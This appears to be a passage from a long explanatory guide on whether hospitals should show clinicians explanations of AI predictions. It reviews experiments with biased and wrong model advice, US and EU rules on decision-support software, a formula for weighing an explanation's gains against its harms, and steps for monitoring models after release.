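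The clinicians assessed the first two cases without help and were right 73% of the time. For the next six, they saw a model's predictions. The researchers had randomly assigned 226 of them to see heat maps as well, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced each prediction. Some predictions came from standard models and others from deliberately biased ones, such as a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports how accuracy changed from the 73% baseline, in percentage points:

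| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models, and according to the news site Healthcare Dive, this improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

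The researchers meant the model's faults to be obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the X-rays, from a patient without pneumonia. The heat map highlights the bones, whose density is a sign of age, but not the lungs. Jabbour expected clinicians to see that the model was using the wrong part of the image and ignore its prediction, but some still diagnosed pneumonia.

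In the husky experiment, by contrast, nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations. The students looked at ten predictions together to decide whether to trust a model, whereas the clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time. Nearly 67% of the clinicians also did not know that a model could be systematically biased. A clinician who does not suspect that the model is faulty may mistake highlighted bones for a subtle sign of disease.

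AI experts might also have missed the bias. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations did not help participants who weren't warned about shortcuts, even though about half of the participants had trained a model. The task and the lack of a warning may matter more than the reader's profession.

Jabbour and colleagues tested only heat maps, which show where the evidence for a prediction is, so the reader has to work out what that evidence was. The sentence "This prediction depends mainly on signs of the patient's age" might have worked better. The participants were also younger than the average clinician, and they were completing a web survey rather than treating real patients.

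### Where doctors look when advice is unsafe

Explanations can't help a doctor who doesn't read them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded what 19 intensive care physicians looked at in a hospital's simulation suite. Each physician examined a mannequin and its charts in six sepsis scenarios, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. The physician prescribed doses of fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, then saw an AI recommendation, either safe or deliberately dangerous, on a large screen and could change the doses. The screen also showed four explanations, including a chart of feature importance and influential examples from the training data.

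The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on an explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers calculated that their sample was too small to detect such a difference reliably, so the physicians may have looked at the explanations a little more when the advice was unsafe.

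For each patient, however, the four explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a physician who ignored them missed no clue that a dose was dangerous. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for an intensive care doctor to recognise without help. On average, the physicians' final vasopressor dose differed from the unsafe recommendation by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe one by only 0.04, which suggests that they rejected the worst advice. Fluid doses showed no such pattern.

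The study is therefore good evidence that doctors look harder at dangerous advice, but it does little to show whether a relevant explanation would help them reject it. It also gives another reason to distrust ratings. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more.

A stricter design changes the explanation but keeps the advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for ten cases. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions to create false explanations, and had experts check that none described a rare but plausible case. Clinicians first decided alone, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the false explanation, without knowing it was false. If a false explanation makes clinicians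 as confident and accurate as a real one, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

### Chest X-rays with marked areas

Explanations have helped more in experiments where the advice was right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists and other physicians eight chest X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis, and marked where the problem was on some of them. The marks raised the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, but this could have been due to chance.

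The experiment doesn't establish that explanations help only non-experts, although these figures are often read that way. The gap between 5.7 and 3.4 is small, and the researchers did not report a direct test of whether the marks helped one group more than the other. The radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest case the marks appeared to help them considerably.

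All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who always copied it would have got a perfect score. The results show that marks help physicians use good advice, but not whether the same marks would make bad advice harder to reject.

A later experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, included wrong advice. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI system, six right and two wrong. About half the physicians saw boxes around the areas that supported the suggestion, which the researchers called a local explanation. The rest saw the X-ray next to a typical image of the suggested disease, which the researchers called a global explanation. This use of "global" differs from its use for a ranking of features across all patients.

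When the advice was right, the physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical images. The difference for wrong advice was not statistically significant, but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the researchers had little chance of detecting a difference.

A hospital can combine these rates with its own model's error rate, as in the example above. If a model is right 90% of the time, physicians would be correct for 86% of patients when shown boxes and 79% when shown typical images. At face value, boxes are better than typical images for any model that is right more than a quarter of the time. This assumes physicians would behave the same way with a more accurate model, but they might well check it less.

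Physicians who saw the boxes also aligned their diagnosis with the advice more quickly, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpreted this as relying on the advice without verifying it. An explanation that is quick to read can therefore make physicians more accurate while leading them to check the advice less. The physicians did not find either type of explanation clearly more useful, so their opinions would not have revealed the difference.

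No group in this experiment saw the advice without an explanation. We can't tell whether participants did better with boxes or typical images than they would have with the advice alone, or how much of their poor performance with wrong advice was due to difficult cases.

### Clinicians who improve and clinicians who get worse

In the ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians judged 65 images at each stage and always saw the explanations in the last stage. They had more practice by then, so the explanations may not have caused even the small improvement of 1.4 days.

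Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of estimates, which was not a statistically significant change. In the last stage, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance, so the clinicians' usual mistake was to ignore the model's estimate when it was better than their own. A display that encouraged caution would have made that mistake more common.

Individual clinicians reacted very differently, which the averages don't show. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image in both stages. Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, these two could score well on appropriate reliance without judging individual estimates at all.

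Results for skin cancer are similarly mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, by Chanda and colleagues, reports that AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and that explanations brought no further gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations; 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

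Some of the 20 may have done worse by chance, since people's scores vary between tests even when nothing has changed. The 2025 result is still one of the clearest in favour of explanations, because it compares explained predictions with unexplained ones. But the accuracy figures average the dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity, and do not separate right predictions from wrong ones. The improvement could come from accepting more right predictions, catching more wrong ones, or both.

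### Why the results differ

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count gives small studies the same weight as large ones, and some of the six that found no change may have missed a real effect. It still rules out a blanket claim that explanations help or that they don't.

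The results for wrong advice conflict too. In three studies in the review, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanations for wrong advice. Only 13 of the 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately, so most of them cannot show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. When a model is much better than the clinicians, as it was at estimating fetal age, almost anything that makes them accept its advice more often improves their average performance. When clinicians are already good, accepting more advice helps them little, and wrong advice does more damage. Of the 45 studies, 36 concerned diagnosis and 29 used images or video, so there is much less evidence about LIME or SHAP charts of blood tests and past illnesses. When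 an explanation draws a box on an X-ray, a clinician can look at the marked area, but there is nothing comparable to look at when it shows a bar for creatinine.

Experience protects clinicians only partly against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

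Non-experts often have more to gain from correct advice because they make more mistakes without it, but they are also less able to recognise wrong advice. Experts recognise more errors but also reject more good advice. According to Jackson and colleagues, experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts in five of the ten studies that compared them, and the other five found no clear pattern. A radiologist and an emergency doctor reading the same X-ray may therefore need different help, although both are clinicians, which complicates any plan to design one explanation for AI experts and another for clinicians.

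The type of explanation also matters, and fluent explanations do not necessarily help people find errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, adding written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers counted the overall result as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but warned against concluding that explanations had helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

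These results perhaps make the most sense if we ask whether the reader can check the explanation against the patient. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to verify advice than to accept it blindly. If an explanation draws a box around a shadow on the lung, a radiologist can look at the shadow and decide whether it is pneumonia, but an emergency doctor may not be able to interpret it.

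A SHAP or LIME chart allows only part of such a check. Suppose the chart for the invented heart-attack patient lists past angina. A doctor can ask whether the patient had angina and may discover an error in the record. But the doctor can't examine the patient to find out whether angina should count for 50 points, or whether the model has left out something more important. The chart helps the doctor catch wrong inputs, but it is much less useful when the inputs are correct and the model has combined them badly.

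Clinicians can check citations, but checking takes time. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click a link to verify them. Doctors may be more careful than people searching the web, but a source that nobody opens can make wrong advice more persuasive without helping anyone catch it. This would fit the results for the 46 physicians.

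### Asking for a first judgement

One remedy is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the model's advice. They can then compare the two, and the hospital can see how the advice changed their opinion. The UK regulator's pilot used this procedure, but most of its clinicians still gave up one correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one.

However, Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared giving advice before clinicians made their own assessment with giving it afterwards, and clinicians performed better when the advice came first. This may be because people are reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. That reluctance protects them from wrong advice but also makes them reject correct advice, so it can easily do more harm than good if the model is usually right.

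Bjelogrlic and colleagues also cite experiments by Cabitza and colleagues (2026) with systems that offered a second opinion, in which ignoring right advice was more common and did more damage than following wrong advice. Asking clinicians for a first judgement would help in a hospital where they defer too readily, but could do harm where they already ignore good advice. A hospital has to measure both errors to know which problem it has.

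Other designs, called cognitive forcing, make people stop and think before they can accept advice. According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, these designs reduce over-reliance but make the system less usable. A forced pause before every alert would take up a lot of time in an intensive care unit, and staff might learn to click through it.

### Giving less direct advice

Sivaraman and colleagues tested whether physicians would think more independently if the advice was less direct. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician also treated one randomly chosen case without advice.

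The physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who saw options to consider and 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Only the difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that any of the three formats was better than no advice.

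Always following the single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw it relied on it too much in one respect, because they chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided physicians did, with no clear sign that they were more selective when the recommendation was poor. But when it was poor, many chose a treatment one step away, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these treatments were often optimal. Seven participants, five of whom had seen the single recommendation, wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

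This makes it harder to score advice simply as accepted or rejected. A physician who improves a poor recommendation has neither followed it nor ignored it, and an experiment that offers only those two choices will miss the benefit. Researchers studying doses should record the final treatment and judge both its quality and its distance from the advice. The experiment compared formats of advice, not explanations, but its results are a reason not to assume that giving clinicians more options and more to read will make them more careful. Some physicians found it frustrating to receive conflicting options with similar confidence.

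### Training and shown uncertainty

Training clinicians about AI has had discouraging results so far. It seems a natural remedy because most participants in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not know that a model could be systematically biased. But Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians trained to use AI still deferred to wrong advice from a language model. In the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and greater knowledge of AI either had no effect on performance or was associated with worse performance.

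General lessons about AI may be too abstract to use at the bedside. More specific training would show clinicians examples of errors their own hospital's model makes, such as overestimating pneumonia in patients over 80, and tell them after each practice case whether they were right to follow the model. Jackson and colleagues found that none of 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one tracked how clinicians' use of AI changed over time. People usually learn how far to trust a tool by seeing when it fails, so single-session experiments may underestimate what clinicians can learn.

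Showing clinicians the model's uncertainty could help them decide which advice to check. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which showing uncertainty improved diagnosis overall, although clinicians did worse when the AI's stated certainty was high. The clinicians may have stopped checking the advice in those cases.

In the X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, the stated confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was right. It still changed how explanations worked. When the advice was right, boxes were better than typical images for radiologists only if the stated confidence was low, and for other physicians only if it was high. The researchers also drew more precise boxes for high confidence, so the number may not have been the only cause. Since the number was random, this experiment can't show whether a meaningful confidence figure would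 help clinicians catch errors. A fair test needs a model whose confidence matches how often it is right, and enough wrong advice at each confidence level to measure how clinicians respond.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

A more radical remedy is to have clinicians decide without seeing the model's advice, then combine their decision with the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this approach with explained advice under 16 conditions, using 50,390 decisions that 1,423 people had made in earlier experiments. Combining independent judgements was more accurate in 11 of the 16. For the dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, whereas adding explanations to the AI's predictions had not improved accuracy.

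Independence helps because a clinician who has not seen the model's wrong answer can't be drawn towards it, so a disagreement between the two is a genuine warning. The approach did worse when people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they judged correctly only 51.1% of the time by themselves, barely better than chance. It therefore suits decisions where clinicians have useful knowledge of their own. However, clinicians lose the chance for a good explanation to show them something they have overlooked, such as a small shadow on an X-ray.

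## How to decide whether clinicians should see an explanation at all

A hospital that wants to use a prediction model can show clinicians the prediction with evidence of how well the model performs, add a local explanation, or replace the model with one simple enough to read. Experts disagree about which is best. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

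### Showing only the prediction and the evidence for it

The best-known case against bedside explanations is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021). The argument has six steps:

1. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced a prediction, but not what the model found there. A bright patch over the lung may contain both a shadow from pneumonia and the edge of the heart.
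2. Doctors fill this gap with their own knowledge and tend to assume that the model used the sign they would have used.
3. The explanation is itself an approximation. It can be wrong even when the prediction is right, and doctors don't know how often this happens.
4. An explanation therefore can't tell a doctor whether to trust the prediction for one patient.
5. Developers and auditors can still use explanations, because they can compare many cases and follow up a suspicion with further tests.
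6. Hospitals should therefore rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from elsewhere, and regulators should not make explanations a condition of use.

Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021. They call the false impression of understanding a black box "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

The argument about heat maps is weaker for patient records, because a LIME chart at least lists the facts behind a prediction. The contrast with developers also gives them too much credit, since data scientists have misread explanation charts and missed models' shortcuts. But unlike a doctor with a waiting patient, they have time to check their conclusions. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Ghassemi, still consider explanation tools useful for debugging.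 For users, they would rather verify a model's outputs or build a readable model.

Defenders of unexplained models often compare them to drugs. Doctors prescribe paracetamol and lithium because these drugs work, although researchers only partly understand how. A hospital could likewise accept an unexplained model if trials showed that it helped patients.

One objection is that a drug's effects carry over to new hospitals more reliably than a model's accuracy does. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Explaining individual predictions would not have fixed the lighting, but a trial run at the hospital would have revealed the problem, so the example supports testing models at each site rather than explaining each prediction.

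A more serious difficulty with the comparison to drugs is that few models have the kind of evidence that drugs need. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised in the US, of which only 22 had been through a randomised controlled trial. A hospital that required such a trial would have to reject most of them.

Two products that give no reasons for their predictions illustrate how much the evidence matters. LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease, was tested prospectively at several sites before its authorisation in 2018, and more than 1,000 US clinical sites now use it. The Epic Sepsis Model reached hospitals without regulatory review and missed most sepsis patients at one large centre. A comparison of two products with such different tasks isn't conclusive, but the sepsis model's main problem was poor predictions,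 which explanations would not have improved.

### Adding a local explanation

The main argument for explanations is that the doctor is responsible for the decision, so it seems unfair to withhold the reasons behind advice that may influence it. Some publications in Blackman and Veerapen's review also warn of defensive medicine, in which doctors follow the software because they expect to be blamed for overruling it.

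Blackman and Veerapen argue that due diligence depends on how a doctor reaches a decision. A careful doctor treats the prediction as one opinion and weighs it against the examination, the history and other tests, whether or not it comes with an explanation. They compare unexplained models to clinical practice guidelines, which doctors use routinely although about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

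The comparison with guidelines is only partly convincing. A guideline may lack good evidence, but a doctor can read its conditions and notice that they don't fit the patient. A doctor can't do this with an unexplained score, although a list of the model's inputs would make much of it possible by showing which relevant facts were missing.

Supporters of explanations say that a doctor can't settle a disagreement with a model that gives no reasons. An explanation can help if the cause of the disagreement is a mistake in the record, but experiments with wrong advice give little reason to expect it to help when the model has weighed correct inputs badly.

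Lawyers disagree about what explanations would add in court. Some argue that a doctor who followed an unexplained prediction could not show that doing so was reasonable. Others argue that courts ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, and that expert witnesses would need the model's validation results and training information more than an attribution chart.

Another reason to offer explanations is that a doctor may have to justify a diagnosis or treatment to a patient. Blackman and Veerapen point out that informed consent has never required doctors to know how a treatment works, and that doctors often diagnose conditions whose cause nobody knows. They also argue that a doctor who has other evidence for a treatment can explain that evidence to the patient, while a doctor who has none can't judge the model's explanation either. Their argument leaves out a common situation in which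 the doctor knows enough to notice a wrong input but not enough to decide without help.

Surveys of patients don't resolve the question. In one study that Hekler and Buettner cite, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with unexplained AI even if it was more than 98% accurate. In another, dermatology patients ranked explainability above accuracy. But when members of UK citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system for healthcare, 86% to 92% chose accuracy. People may want both and give up the explanation only when they learn that keeping it means lower accuracy. Patients also tend to ask what a prediction means for their health and treatment, which they can't learn from a list of attributions.

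The case for explanations is strongest when a model helps to ration care. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that such decisions must be explainable to be fair, because a patient who is refused an intensive care bed should be able to challenge the reasons. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the person who makes the final decision can give those reasons. That works only if the person really decides, because if staff nearly always follow the model's score, the reasons they give may not be the ones that determined who got the bed.

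### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the choice between explained and unexplained black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation can't match a black box completely. If it did, a hospital could use the explanation instead of the black box. So the explanation must be wrong for some patients, and a doctor can't tell which ones.

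Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as diagnoses and laboratory values. The pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues is an example. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) say that the difference in performance is often minimal in medicine.

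The invented heart-attack model is simple enough to read. A hospital could print a card showing the model's starting risk and the points it adds for each factor or combination. Doctors would not need LIME, and the AI team would not have to choose a kernel width or decide between conflicting attributions.

Blackman and Veerapen object that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, but developers never have the best possible model, only one trained on limited data. A simpler model may do better on new patients because it is less likely to have learned accidental patterns. To find out, developers have to train both a readable model and a more complex one and compare them. For scans, where the inputs are millions of pixels, a readable model that performs as well may be much harder to build.

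Even a readable model may not help doctors catch its errors. According to Abgrall and colleagues, people seem less able to notice large errors when a model emphasises explainability, perhaps because they have too much information to take in. A model with 200 weights is also not readable in practice, even if every weight is visible.

The weights of a readable model don't show what causes disease. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that a patient would soon die. A readable model could give the visit a large positive weight, which would correctly describe the data, but cancelling the visit would not save the patient. If the hospital started offering visits to everyone, the predictions would become less accurate.

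The asthma problem is harder to recognise because asthma is a medical fact about the patient. The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, argues that with better data on treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But if a hospital sends nearly all patients with asthma to intensive care, it has almost no data that could teach this to any model, readable or not.

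### What the rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. Since 2016, US law has excluded decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

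The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, gives the agency's interpretation of these criteria. The criteria are law, but the agency's recommendations on how to meet them are not binding. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list what a developer should provide for the fourth criterion:

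- the software's purpose and intended users
- the medical information it needs as input
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the patient, and anything known or unknown that the professional should consider.

Most of the list describes the model, and nothing on it specifically calls for SHAP, LIME or any other attribution. The FDA also recommends putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader.

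An explanation can't make up for a lack of time. The FDA considers people more likely to defer to software in an emergency, when they can't weigh other information. In one of its examples, a program predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this program if it meets the other conditions, but would oversee it as a device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA also treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, although Hekler and Buettner list the Epic Sepsis Model as exempt. If a product fails the fourth criterion, the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, but the product isn't banned.

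The European Union's AI Act places duties on both developers and hospitals. It classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. As published in 2024, it contains four articles that matter here:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, its performance for particular groups.
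- Article 14 requires a design that allows human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output.
- Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.
- Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

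Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for triaging emergency patients or deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. It does not cover a diagnostic program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since such programs fall under Annex I. Where the article applies, patients are entitled to an account of the decision, which need not include a list of attributions.

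Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and says the EU only gained more time. Europe's data protection law also entitles people to information about automated decisions, but lawyers dispute whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and the clearest wording is in a non-binding part of the law.

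In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. These non-binding principles define transparency as clearly communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The words "when available" allow for devices that nobody can explain. The regulators also want users to learn about known biases, data gaps and updates at a time and in a form that suits them.

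The table separates duties about the model from duties about a single decision.

| Rule | About the model | About the single decision |
|---|---|---|
| US decision support criteria, as the FDA interprets them | Describe its purpose, inputs, development and validation | Let the professional review the basis for the recommendation |
| EU Article 13 | Provide instructions with its accuracy, risks and limits | Make the output possible to interpret |
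| EU Article 14 | Design it for human oversight | Let a person disregard or reverse the output |
| EU Article 26 | Monitor it and keep its logs | Assign competent people to oversee its use |
| EU Article 86 | – | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected |
| Joint principles | Communicate its performance, biases and updates | Communicate its logic, when available |

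None of these rules requires clinicians to see a local explanation of every prediction. A hospital can therefore decide whether to show explanations mainly on clinical grounds, but it should get legal advice if it uses a model to ration care.

### What a hospital should show

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* proposes that the minimum explanation should depend on the needs and risks of each clinical situation. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA suggested judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Both criteria are also useful for prediction models. A hospital can then work through the following steps.

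1. Write down the decision the prediction should inform, who will make it, how long they have and what harm each kind of error could do.
2. Run the model on current patients without showing staff the results. If it predicts poorly, or adds nothing to what staff already know, do not release it. A good explanation is no reason to keep a bad model.
3. Train a readable model on the same data. Before comparing the two, decide how many extra errors per 1,000 patients would be acceptable in exchange for a model that people can read.
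4. Design a basic display with the prediction, how often similar predictions were right, the model's inputs and the important facts it lacks.
5. If the chosen model is a black box, check whether its local explanations are faithful and stable. Then randomly assign clinicians to the basic display or the same display with an explanation, and score right and wrong advice separately.

The results of the last step can go into a simple formula. Let $p$ be the proportion of patients for whom the model's advice is right. Let $g$ be the increase in correct decisions that the explanation brings when the advice is right, and $l$ the decrease when it is wrong, both as proportions. Let $h$ be how many times as harmful a new error is as a prevented one. The explanation does more good than harm if

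$$p \, g > (1 - p) \, l \, h$$

Suppose the model is right for 80% of patients, and the explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 4 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 10 when the model is wrong. Among 1,000 patients, the explanation prevents 32 errors (800 × 0.04) and causes 20 (200 × 0.10). The explanation is worth showing only if a new error is less than 1.6 times as harmful as a prevented one. If the model were right for 90% of patients, the explanation would prevent 36 errors and cause 10, and the limit would rise to 3.6.

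These estimates need enough cases of wrong advice. If the true loss could be anywhere from 2 to 18 points, the explanation might cause between 4 and 36 errors, so the hospital would not know whether it helps. To estimate the loss to within about 8 points, a hospital needs roughly 300 judgements of wrong advice with the explanation and 300 without. It needs more if each clinician judges several cases, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. A small hospital could run the test jointly with others that use the same model.

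| What the hospital finds | What clinicians should see |
|---|---|
| The model predicts poorly or adds nothing | No prediction |
| A readable model is accurate enough | The readable model's prediction and how it adds up |
| Staff have only seconds or a few minutes | The prediction, the most relevant measurements and the model's track record, with any explanation on request |
| The explanation improves decisions overall, allowing for harm | The basic display and the explanation |
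| The explanation makes decisions worse, or the test is inconclusive | The basic display only |

Leaving the explanation out after an inconclusive test is a judgement call. It seems reasonable to require evidence of a benefit first, because an explanation takes time to read and can make wrong advice more persuasive. However, clinicians may ignore a good model if it gives no reasons. A test that measures final decisions can detect this, because clinicians who didn't see the explanation would make more errors than those who saw it when the advice was right. The AI team can still use explanations that clinicians don't see.

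### What to monitor after release

Monitoring has to cover the model, the explanations and the clinicians' decisions. The AI team should track the model's accuracy, calibration and number of alerts, overall and for important groups of patients. It should decide in advance which changes will trigger a review. For example, a threshold for daily alerts might have flagged the pandemic surge in sepsis alerts before nurses complained.

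A model can seem to overestimate risk because its alerts help patients. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 40%, and 40 of them would deteriorate under the usual care. The alerts prompt earlier treatment, which prevents 15 patients from deteriorating, so only 25 do. An expert who saw only the outcomes might conclude that the model's predictions were too high and lower them to 25%. Staff would then receive fewer of the alerts that had led to earlier treatment. The team therefore needs to record what staff did after each alert, and compare the results with those from the period when the model ran but no one saw its predictions.

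The team should track how often the explanations fail their checks and for which patients. It should repeat the checks after every update, because retraining can change the explanations. If the display has changed or the model's error rate has risen, the result of the original test with clinicians may no longer hold. In the example above, an explanation that is worth showing when the model is right for 90% of patients could do more harm than good when it is right for 80%, if new errors are twice as harmful as prevented ones.

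The hospital should record when clinicians overrule the model and, where possible, whether the clinician or the model was right. If clinicians overrule the model less often over time, it may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking it. Reviewing a random sample of accepted predictions helps to distinguish the two. Abgrall and colleagues also recommend a channel for feedback and a procedure for reporting harm. The hospital should name someone with the authority to switch off the explanation, or the whole model, when those reports reveal a problem.
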